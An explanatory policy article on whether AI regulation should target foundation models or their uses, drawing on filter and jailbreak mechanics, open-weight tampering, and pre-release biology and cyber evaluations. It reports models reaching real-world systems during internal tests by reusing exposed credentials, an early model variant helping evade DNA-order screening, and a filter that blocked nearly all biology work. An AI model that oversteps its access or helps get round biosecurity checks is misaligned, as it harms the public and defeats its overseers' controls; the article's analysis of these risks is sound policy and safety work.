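# Regulating AI at the level of foundation models or of applications, and the limits of output filtering

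## What are a foundation model, an application and an output filter, and where can rules attach?

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on very broad data and that others then adapt to many tasks. An application is a product or service built on a foundation model for a particular use, such as coding, tutoring or sorting job applicants. *A law for foundation models*, a 2023 essay on the OECD's AI policy site, pointed out that one foundation model can be the basis for thousands of applications. Companies that run these models usually add filters, separate programs that check incoming requests and outgoing answers and block some of them.

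Lawmakers who want to prevent harm from AI can place duties on the company that makes the foundation model, the businesses that build applications, the people who use them, or several of these. The choice matters most for abilities that could cause large-scale damage, such as helping people make pathogens or break into computer systems. Much of the argument about where to place duties depends on how a model is made and delivered, and who has control at each step.

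### From raw data to a working product

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives the fullest public account of those steps. It uses the term "general-purpose AI" for much the same technology. A modern model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Training adjusts the weights, and for practical purposes the finished weights are the model. Anyone who has the file containing them and enough computing power can run the model.

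The developer begins by collecting and cleaning an enormous quantity of text, images or other material, mostly from the internet. It can then remove hazardous material so that the model never learns it (pretraining data filtering). During pretraining, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Some developers rent the chips, but the developer alone makes the decisions at this stage.

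Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge but no particular disposition to use it helpfully or carefully. Developers instill that disposition through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more deliberately chosen set of examples. To teach the model to follow instructions, they show it good answers written by people and reward it for answers that human raters prefer. Safety fine-tuning uses the same techniques to teach the model to refuse harmful requests. Both kinds of fine-tuning change the weights, but neither reliably erases what the model learned before, so a model that refuses to explain something may still contain the explanation. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it.

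Fine-tuning needs far less computing power than pretraining, so people other than the original developer can do it. They do it for ordinary reasons, such as adapting a model to legal drafting or to a language that the original training data barely covered.

Next the developer combines the model with other components to make a system that people can use. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and content filters. The company that runs the system on its servers is its host, or provider, and is often also the developer. Other businesses can build applications that send requests to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software use another. A shop's customer-service chatbot may be another company's model with the shop's name on it. The shop decides what the chatbot is for and who may use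 it, and the customer decides what to ask. The provider still holds the weights, can see the traffic and can change the model.

The phrase "base model" causes confusion in this debate because it has two meanings. Engineers use it for what pretraining produces, before any training to follow instructions or refuse. In policy debate it usually means the finished foundation model on which others build, including its safety fine-tuning. The *International AI Safety Report* uses both meanings. Its table of development stages applies "base model" to the product of pretraining and, a few rows down, to whatever a developer makes accessible at release. People who want to regulate "at the level of the base model" mean the finished model, and "foundation model" is a less ambiguous name for it.

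### Filters, jailbreaks and access to the weights

An input filter checks a request before the model answers it, and an output filter checks the answer, often piece by piece while the model is still producing it. Either one is typically a classifier, a smaller AI model trained to sort harmful text from harmless text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes another type, the exchange classifier, developed at the AI company Anthropic. It examines the answer together with the request, because some answers look harmless until the reader knows the question. A provider can tighten or loosen these filters without retraining the model they protect.

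A jailbreak is an input that gets a safeguarded model to do what its safeguards should prevent. It may have to defeat the model's training to refuse, the filters around the model, or both. Cunningham and colleagues, following an earlier Anthropic paper, count a jailbreak as universal if it consistently gets past the safeguards on most of the target questions in a given field. Universal jailbreaks worry developers more than other jailbreaks do because someone who has found one does not need to start again with each new question. But a jailbreak does not change the model's weights, and a provider that notices one can try to block it for all users.

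That remedy depends on the provider keeping the weights. Users can reach a hosted model only through its provider's servers, but the kind of access varies. The *International AI Safety Report* lists Midjourney's image generator as a model that people can use only through a specific product, Anthropic's Claude 4 as one that outside software can call through an API, and OpenAI's GPT-5 as one that customers can also fine-tune while the company keeps the weights. Fine-tuning access somewhat weakens the distinction between hosted models and models whose weights users hold. In several of the tampering studies that Casper and colleagues cite, researchers altered models through fine-tuning services of this kind, without holding the weights.

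Anyone can download the trained weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, run them on their own machines and alter them. Such models are often called open source, usually wrongly, because most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and code. Open weights let researchers inspect the models, small companies build on them without paying for pretraining, and hospitals keep patient data on their own computers. The *International AI Safety Report* estimated in February 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year.

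### One question, asked twice

Suppose a scientist is growing a virus for a live vaccine, but the virus won't multiply, and she asks an AI system what to change. Her request is hard to judge because making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen that the vaccine protects against, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains, and people with bad intentions know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Together, the published accounts of Anthropic and OpenAI give a fair idea of how a hosted service handles a question like hers.

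The answer she gets depends first on who she is. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to all users. Mythos is for organisations that have applied for access and passed a vetting programme. If her institute has passed, she may get a full answer from Mythos. Otherwise, she has to use Fable, like any other member of the public.

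A filter then checks her question. On Fable 5, as Anthropic described the system in August 2026, a virology request like hers triggers a classifier, and the system passes the question to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Anthropic deliberately sets the boundary cautiously, so the filter also catches questions that are very probably harmless. When Fable 5 first came out, the filter blocked almost all biology. The August update cut rerouted biology requests by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, but the filter still blocked virology.

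If the service lets the question through, the model's training affects how it responds. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) says the company trains its models to refuse openly harmful requests and to answer ambiguous ones in general terms, without step-by-step instructions or laboratory troubleshooting. The scientist would get some background on the biology but no fix for her experiment. If the model did produce the fix, perhaps because she had found a jailbreak, a monitor checking the output could still block it.

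OpenAI also runs an automated review after it blocks an answer, and brings in human reviewers where needed. The company can suspend an account for misuse and, in egregious cases, may notify the police. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos customers for 30 days by default to look for misuse, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*. If the scientist had asked through another firm's application, such as an electronic lab notebook, that firm could have added its own limits on who may log in and what the assistant will discuss.

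After release, the provider can also update the filters, revoke access or shut the whole system down. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists these powers as the main difference between closed and open release. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI went back to the previous version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an update had made the model excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm.

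Now suppose that the developer had published the model's weights, and that the scientist runs a copy on her institute's own machines. Nobody vets her. Her question goes straight to the model and the answer comes straight back, because the input and output filters were separate programs on the provider's servers. The provider can't log or review the exchange, and she has no account for it to suspend. Casper and colleagues think it worthwhile for developers to publish filters alongside the weights, but they add that switching them off is trivial for anyone who holds the model.

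The safety fine-tuning comes with the download, since it is in the weights, so at first she may well get the same guarded reply. But she can retrain the model until it stops refusing, or look for a copy that somebody else has already altered. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Her copy will also lack anything the developer filtered out of the pretraining data. To add it back, she would have to find that material and train the model on it.

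If the developer of an open-weight model later finds that the model is more dangerous than it thought, it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. Download sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users but does not remove copies that people have stored or posted elsewhere. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) heavily emphasizes design and training because a developer cannot revise those choices once the weights are out.

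A company can host an open-weight model behind its own filters. Its customers then use the model through most of the same layers, which that company controls, but everyone else can still use a copy without them.

### Where a legal duty can attach

Each party along this route is a possible target for the law:

- **Training.** A developer must notify a regulator before it starts a training run above a certain size.
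- **Release.** A developer must test a model for dangerous abilities before anyone outside the company can use or download it.
- **The developing company.** Any firm that spends more than a set sum on AI development must publish a safety plan and follow it, whichever models it makes.
- **Hosting and distribution.** A cloud provider must check the identity of customers who run powerful models, or a download site must remove a model when a court orders it.
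- **The application.** A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants must test it for discrimination first.
- **The user.** A hospital must have a doctor confirm any diagnosis that an AI system suggests.

Duties at training and release are model-level regulation, because they apply whatever the model is later used for. Duties that depend on the developer's size or activity are entity-based regulation. Use-based regulation covers the application and the user, and it applies only once somebody uses the model for a particular purpose. Rules on hosting and distribution can go with either approach. A legislature can also regulate at several points, as the European Parliament did in a 2023 draft that spread duties from the maker of a foundation model to a city using a hiring tool built on it. Some relevant duties fall outside the AI industry, such as screening by companies that make synthetic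 DNA to order.

A duty is of little use if the party that bears it lacks the control or knowledge to carry it out. The city cannot inspect the data used to train the model in its hiring tool, and the developer of an open-weight model generally cannot see how people use their copies.

Supporters of model-level regulation argue that dangerous abilities arise in the foundation model, so the law must apply to its developer before release, while one party still controls all of it. Supporters of use-based regulation answer that the same model can help make a vaccine or a weapon, so the law should target applications, laboratories, software and users, where harm happens and where rules can treat the two uses differently.

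## Why do some argue that dangerous capability sits in the foundation model?

The best-known version of the argument dates from late 2023, when EU negotiators were deciding whether the AI Act should cover foundation models at all. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and others signed two open letters urging them to include these models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Give me compromise, or give me chaos*, reprinted much of both letters, which he had signed himself. Written out as premises, the argument in its full form runs:

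1. A model learns its dangerous abilities in training, before anyone builds an application on it.
2. Safety fine-tuning hides those abilities without deleting them.
3. One foundation model feeds thousands of applications.
4. Few companies can train such models.
5. Nobody can recall a model's weights after release.
6. Rules on use do not reach a model that someone has stolen, or one that only its developer uses.

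Supporters conclude that the law should place duties on the developer before release. The signatories told the German government that if nobody deals with severe risks in the model itself, "they won't be mitigated at all".

*Protect the EU AI Act*, by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, argues that application developers must manage the risks of their own uses but cannot undo the model developer's choices of data and design. It also responds to opponents of regulating foundation models, who often compare a general-purpose model to a hammer because nothing in a hammer's design can stop its owner from hitting someone with it. The institute answers that few other products can give people instructions for making malware or spreading pathogens, and that limits on developing and distributing a technology can reduce the damage it does, whoever uses it.

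### Training, and the single point of failure

The argument depends mainly on the claims about training, because if a dangerous ability came mainly from the application, the model's developer would be the wrong party to regulate. The most direct evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which compared several models trained from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text about dual-use biology, meaning biology that can be used for good or harm. The models trained without this text did poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful to an attacker, and the researchers saw no loss of ability elsewhere. The models were small, and answering test questions is far from planning an experiment, but the comparison does identify the training data as the source of the knowledge.

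O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leaves them in place. A little more training on a related task can revive an ability that seemed lost.

One of the open letters called a foundation model a potential "single point of failure for thousands of downstream applications". Engineers use the phrase for a part whose breakdown stops everything that depends on it. The phrase fits ordinary defects well. If the training data contain a bias, every product built on the model starts out with that bias. Repairs spread the same way. When OpenAI withdrew the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, the businesses using the model did not each have to find their own fix.

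The phrase fits deliberate misuse less well. An attacker needs only one application to fail, and each new application is another possible way in. A weakness in the model's own safeguards is worse than a weakness in a single application because an attacker can try to exploit it through every application built on the model. But a careless application developer can open a route that the model's developer had closed elsewhere.

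The signatories estimated in 2023 that rules for the largest models would cover fewer than 20 companies worldwide, while thousands of businesses in the EU would deploy those models. Regulating so few companies would make supervision feasible and spare small firms a burden that few could manage. But the estimate comes from campaigners, holds only while training stays expensive, and leaves out everyone who fine-tunes a model after its release.

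If an open-weight model cannot be recalled after release, a regulator who waits to see how people misuse it will act too late.

### One checkpoint under several sets of safeguards

If the dangerous capability is in the model itself, changing the safeguards should change how often the model helps but not how much it can do. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) comes close to testing this directly. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks from AI, gained access to OpenAI's flagship model on 26 October 2026, three weeks before the public did. OpenAI supplied variants that shared one checkpoint, a saved state of the trained weights, but had different safeguards. One ran without the classifiers that screen for hazardous biology. Another, the "railfree" variant, which OpenAI has not released, lacked both the classifiers and the model's own biological safeguards.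 Others had all the safeguards of the public product. The comparison may be slightly imperfect, since a model's refusals normally come from training and OpenAI probably had to adjust the weights to remove them.

The first variant without classifiers scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with a baseline of 21.6% for human experts. The test is a set of difficult questions drawn from research and laboratory work. The variant did about as well on a newer edition that is harder to pass by shortcuts. SecureBio's chart of the original test shows four variants of the model scoring between roughly 59% and 62%.

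All these knowledge scores exclude the questions a model refused, so they measure only how often it was right when it answered. They overstate the help a member of the public would get with the full safeguards in place. Variants that refused different questions were also scored on slightly different sets of questions. Allowing for that, the variants' scores are close together, as we would expect if the capability sits in the foundation model.

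Earlier models had also scored high. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on the virology test, but lower on two other biology tests. In April, SecureBio had already tested an early version of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological filtering switched off, and found that it beat all of SecureBio's expert scores on knowledge tests.

In one of SecureBio's practical tests, an agent, meaning a model that carries out a long task by itself with software tools, has to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific papers about it. The railfree variant achieved between 77.9% and 106.6% of the published tool's performance, depending on the task, so some of its rebuilt tools outperformed the originals. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had averaged 82%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

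Another test concerned orders for synthetic DNA. Companies that make DNA screen incoming orders for dangerous sequences, and SecureBio measured whether an agent could get round that screening. The railfree variant scored 69.8%, a little below the 72.8% of GPT-6 Astra's railfree variant. Whether the other variants would attempt the task at all depended on their safeguards:

| Variant of GPT-6.2 Astra | Biological classifiers | Screening-evasion requests refused |
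|---|---|---|
| Railfree | Off | 0% |
| Early variant | Off | 2.1% |
| Updated variant | Off | 100% |
| Three production configurations | On | 100% |

Earlier OpenAI checkpoints had refused every such request without help from classifiers, and SecureBio considered the early variant's 2.1% its most consequential finding. In some cases that variant replaced the hazardous sequence with a harmless one before helping. This lowered the direct risk, but SecureBio warned that the help could still transfer to harmful sequences. SecureBio gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI then provided the updated variant, which refused every request on this test without classifiers.

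A business that built an application on the public model could hardly have discovered this gap, because the classifiers blocked every request. Only someone who could switch the classifiers off could see the weakness, and only someone with control of the model could repair it. This is good evidence for the signatories' claim that only the provider can deal with a model's inherent risks.

But the production classifiers also kept working throughout the assessment, so on this test, at least, the public could not use the ability in the weights. SecureBio wants both layers because users may jailbreak the classifiers and because companies switch them off for trusted customers.

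### Breaking into a hardened network

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of a British government department, has run a comparable test for computer intrusion. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where it can watch a model attempt an attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest range to date. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for the model to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that with Zero Energy, the institute wanted to know whether a model could discover and exploit a route into a well-defended company network when nobody had planted one.

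The institute spent five months on the range. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that it worked with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. No human helped the models. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

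Some conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the cyber safeguards, so customers of the public version could not expect the same results.

The test is still strong evidence that the ability comes from the model, because changing the model turned failure on every attempt into success on every completed run on the same range. Progress was also fast. In April 2026, AISI had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish an easier range, a small and weakly defended network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

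The improvement varies by task. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the private evaluator Irregular reports average success rates of 59% for GPT-6 Astra and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of simulated attack scenarios. On tasks that involved evading detection, the two models scored 52% and 51% respectively. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported at the launch that OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biological and chemical capability.

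### Abilities that no product has used

Evaluators ran those tests shortly before a release, but an ability can matter long before a developer has a product to sell. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies say the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards for cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers. Even so, both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

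Because the companies are withholding their methods, outsiders cannot tell how much of the work was done by the models rather than the researchers. The case still illustrates the premise about internal use. It involved no application or customer, so a rule for deployers or users would not have applied. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards to both their internal and commercial models.

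Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during internal security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its products would have prevented what it calls the Hugging Face incident. If so, those safeguards were not protecting the model when the incident happened. Someone who stole a model's weights could also run it without the developer's filters or monitoring, as anyone who downloads an open-weight model can.

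Supporters of model-level regulation often propose a test before release, but if dangerous capability sits in the model itself, that is a reason not to rely on such a test alone. The test does not cover models that developers never release, and it does not prevent theft. Addressing the risks of internal use requires duties that begin during training or apply to the company as a whole, including duties to secure the weights.

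One developer's caution also cannot contain an ability for long if others are close behind. Two companies made these discoveries separately, which suggests that more will follow. The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Early testing still gives defenders time to act, which is the companies' stated reason for doing it.

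### Tools, instructions and computing time

Critics can reply that weights do nothing by themselves, and that a model becomes dangerous when somebody gives it tools, instructions and enough computing time. AISI's own results show the effect of computing time. For the easier range, it plotted the number of attack steps each model completed against the number of tokens (fragments of words) it had processed, up to 100 million. An evaluator who stopped much earlier could have reported that a model was less capable.

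Recent attacks also depend heavily on the software around the model. In November 2026 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported the agency's explanation that attackers were combining widely available hacking frameworks, which security testers had originally used for defence, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. The weaknesses they exploited were not new, but the attacks were faster, cheaper and larger in scale.

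In biology, part of the dangerous capability may sit in a separate, specialised model. The research organisation RAND tested how well seven leading AI agents could choose specialised biological tools for a given task, then studied how well they could operate two of them. It treats the combination of agent and tool as a possible route to misuse, with its own technical barriers. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that a Stanford team designed a synthetic virus with a different kind of generative AI from the models behind chatbots. It also cites researchers who warn that developers often release new biological models without basic safety assessments. A law that covered only the largest general-purpose models could miss these biological models.

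Models can also get knowledge after training. O'Brien and colleagues found that models they had kept from learning hazardous biology could still use such information when someone supplied it with the question, for instance through a search tool.

These points weaken the claim that dangerous capability sits in the foundation model alone. They are a weaker objection to regulating the developer, because search tools, hacking frameworks and computing time are easy to obtain, while few organisations can produce a model that solves Zero Energy. They also affect how a developer should test its model. Tests run with poor tools and a small budget may understate what the model can do, and a sound result can become outdated when someone writes better software around the same weights.

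### From test scores to the laboratory bench

To find out whether a model would help someone grow a virus, researchers have to measure uplift, which is how much further people get with the model than without it. A high score on a virology test does not show this. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured uplift in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Earlier hands-on studies were mostly short or involved ten people or fewer. This one recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and ran for eight weeks, from June to August 2025.

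The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone worked on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus of a kind common in gene therapy. Participants had an equipped laboratory and safety training, but no protocols or teacher. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

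Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. AI users did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), although a gap of that size could be chance. They also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. After the trial, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

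The chat records and surveys suggest why the models helped only modestly. They often gave wrong DNA sequences or reagents for the assembly task, and novices lacked the background to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn to handle cells by watching someone do it. Over the eight weeks, trust in the models fell among participants who used them and rose among those who did not.

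Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected much more, predicting that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, against 12% of the internet group. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. It therefore gives good reason to doubt that these models transformed what a beginner could do, but much weaker reason to think they made no difference.

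The study also tested an old generation of models. Participants used Anthropic's Claude 4 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and OpenAI's o3 and its contemporaries, without safety classifiers, and GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. The model that scored 61% on the virology test came out more than a year later. Hong and colleagues caution against reading their figures as a worst-case estimate. On the other hand, they supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, which spared the novices much of what a real attempt would require.

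Computer-based studies can also measure uplift, but they don't test the manual skills that most people in the trial failed at. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for example, 10 novices from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Another 47 novices with scientific or technical backgrounds did programming and agent tasks.

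Trials of novices also don't show how much a model helps a trained scientist, who can spot a wrong answer and already knows how to handle cells. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic disrupted five cases in which people may have been using its models in ways that could support biological weapons. In two of them, Bettelheim and Owens reported, researchers wanted help with experiments that enhance dangerous viruses. Anthropic concluded that state actors of concern are pursuing significant dual-use research and routinely evade its access controls, though it did not take the cases as a sign that attacks with Claude's help were imminent.

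For computer intrusion, test results indicate potential harm more directly, because the model can do the work itself and no one needs manual skill. The main uncertainty is how well real defenders would do with a security team monitoring and the provider's safeguards active.

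## Why do others argue for regulating uses instead?

Opponents of model-level regulation can accept that foundation models have dangerous abilities. They argue that the same ability can be harmless or harmful depending on the setting, so the law should deal with the setting. They often argue together that rules on models fail to prevent misuse, cost too much, and hand power to a few companies and officials. Someone can accept any one of these three claims and reject the other two.

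### A phishing email is an ordinary email

The best-known argument that rules on models fail is *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. In small tests of their own, they found that language models could use public information to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to one person. But the text of such an email is ordinary. It might say that a project deadline is close and ask the reader to open a file. The harmful part is the file, which the model has no access to. A developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by blocking all emails, including those that marketing departments use it to write.

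A developer may be able to fix jailbreaks, but further safety fine-tuning would not help with the phisher's request, because it breaks no rule.

Narayanan and Kapoor took the argument further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. An attack on a company's employees might involve scanning social media, picking out those who have posted personal details, writing each of them a message and using any passwords they reveal. They argue that none of these tasks is inherently malicious on its own. The tasks become an attack when combined, and only the attacker's own software contains the plan for combining them. A developer could give the model more context, such as by letting it read the user's personal data. They reject this because it breaks a basic rule of computer security, that a program should have access only to what its task requires, and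 because it creates new ways to steal data.

The same difficulty arises with product reviews. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that a model can hardly distinguish a real customer who wants help with a review from a spammer who has never touched the product. With disinformation, a propagandist could use even a model that refused to write anything false, by having it summarise real news stories and adding the misleading context himself. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading posts contributed 50 times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false ones.

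They also apply the argument to pathogens. They say that most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about general biology, so a model that was certain never to help one would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. Anthropic's first filter for Fable 5 came close to confirming this, but the company later narrowed it, so developers do have options between helping everyone and refusing everyone.

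A provider can also use information that its model lacks, by vetting a customer before granting access or reviewing an account's whole history. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and think it is far easier to identify misuse afterwards than to build safety into a model, because an analyst may have hundreds of requests to examine and sometimes the attack itself. They suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. But they would place the main defences outside AI companies, in email scanners, software patching and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

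### The exceptions, and O'Keefe's reply

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so developers should train models to refuse to make them. Memorised copyrighted text is another exception. They originally included sexual images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person consented. They still think that refusing to generate any nudes is a reasonable choice, but that refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify.

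A model has no more context for a nude image request than for an email request, yet Narayanan and Kapoor accept refusals for the images and reject them for the emails, because refusing the images burdens legitimate users much less. Lack of context alone therefore can't settle whether a model should refuse.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2024) argues more generally that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it or the place where people use it. He says that choosing the best point takes skill and careful thought, and that blanket statements ruling out one level or the other do not help. His view differs from theirs less than the titles suggest, since they also say that training models to refuse is worthwhile. But his version would have a legislator ask, for each risk, how much ordinary work a refusal would block,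 how much damage one harmful answer could do, and whether anyone could still prevent the damage after the model had answered. Phishing is a poor candidate for model-level rules on all three counts.

For the most extreme risks, some witnesses go further than O'Keefe. Jeremie Harris, of the AI security firm Gladstone AI, told Canadian parliamentarians that some risks "irreducibly, come from the model", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He said nobody can count the uses of a system like ChatGPT, so regulating them one by one is a losing game of whac-a-mole. A commentary in Fortune (2026) draws a different conclusion from much the same fact. It argues that no test before release can cover all the tasks, tools and settings a model will encounter, because nobody can list them and some of the tools do not exist yet. It recommends continuous evaluation in real use, similar to the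 rules for drivers and doctors.

Both points hold, but for different risks. An unpredictable range of uses makes it hard to certify a model as safe in general. But a tester can check for one specific ability, such as breaking into a defended network, and a model that has the ability in the test will still have it in a setting nobody foresaw.

### Marginal risk

If much of what a model offers an attacker is already available elsewhere, restricting the model achieves little. Critics of model-level rules therefore ask about marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what existing models, the internet and other tools already pose. A large collaboration led by Kapoor and Bommasani (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a procedure for open-weight models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises its six steps:

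1. Specify the threat, including who would do what.
2. Assess how large that risk already is without open models.
3. Assess the defences that already exist.
4. Produce evidence of how much the release of the weights would add.
5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

The case for regulating uses relies heavily on the third and fifth steps. Spam filters already stop many phishing emails, whoever wrote them, so making such emails easier to produce may add little harm. Kapoor and Bommasani's group found that past studies of misuse had often covered different steps and so did not address the same questions. It also found too little research to characterise the marginal risk of open models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor, who both worked on the framework, say that applying it showed a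 low marginal risk for automated searches for software flaws and a substantial one for sexual images made without consent.

Those verdicts date from early 2024 and should not be applied to current models, given GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Zero Energy and how closely open-weight models follow closed ones. The method remains more useful than the results. For example, the laboratory trial of novices by Hong and colleagues measured marginal risk, because its comparison group had internet access.

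When models improve in small steps, each release may add little risk over the one before, so every release can pass the marginal risk test while the total risk keeps rising. A regulator can avoid this by also comparing new models with those available at a fixed date in the past. The test does not always favour use-based regulation, since it supports controls on the model when a release's marginal risk is high and the defences are weak.

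### Engines, hammers and programming languages

In November 2023, while EU negotiators were arguing over foundation models, Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral AI, wrote, "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage" (reproduced in Willison, 2023). He argued that nobody regulates the programming language C because people can write malicious software in it. Instead, governments ban the malicious software and strengthen networks. He thought that foundation models were a more abstract way of programming a computer, and that nothing in their behaviour justified treating them differently.

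Others have used the comparison since. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, by the venture capital firm a16z, notes that the law punishes someone who attacks a person with a hammer without regulating how hammers are made. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published a 2026 article titled "Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use". Mistral and a16z both had a financial interest, which is a reason to check the analogy with people who assess machines for a living.

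Safety engineers mostly support Mensch's instinct. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes a humanoid robot that could work in a care home or a factory. In the care home, it has to limit its force when it touches frail people who may move unpredictably. In the factory, the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. An assessment of the robot alone would miss these differences between the two settings.

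But their field does sometimes assess a part on its own. ISO 26262, a safety standard for car electronics, allows for a "safety element out of context", which engineers analyse before they know which vehicle it will go into. McDermid and colleagues think this is difficult. One of them advised on an electric motor that could drive a single wheel or a whole axle, in several arrangements, and analysing them all was more complex than analysing one actual car. A foundation model has far more possible arrangements than a motor. Still, difficulty is a weaker objection than Mensch's "cannot", and aviation authorities routinely certify aircraft engines separately from the aircraft.

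The comparison with C has held up less well. A programmer who writes malicious software in C has to know how to do it, whereas a foundation model can supply that knowledge and, given the right tools, carry out the attack. The model is less like a hammer because it can do more of the work by itself.

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard made a stricter version of the argument. He wrote that a model is a mathematical function that turns some numbers into others, and that it cannot cause harm until someone connects it to something. He concluded that developing a model cannot be harmful. He would regulate risky applications, protect sensitive sites such as chemical laboratories, and require anyone who connects AI to such infrastructure to disclose the connection.

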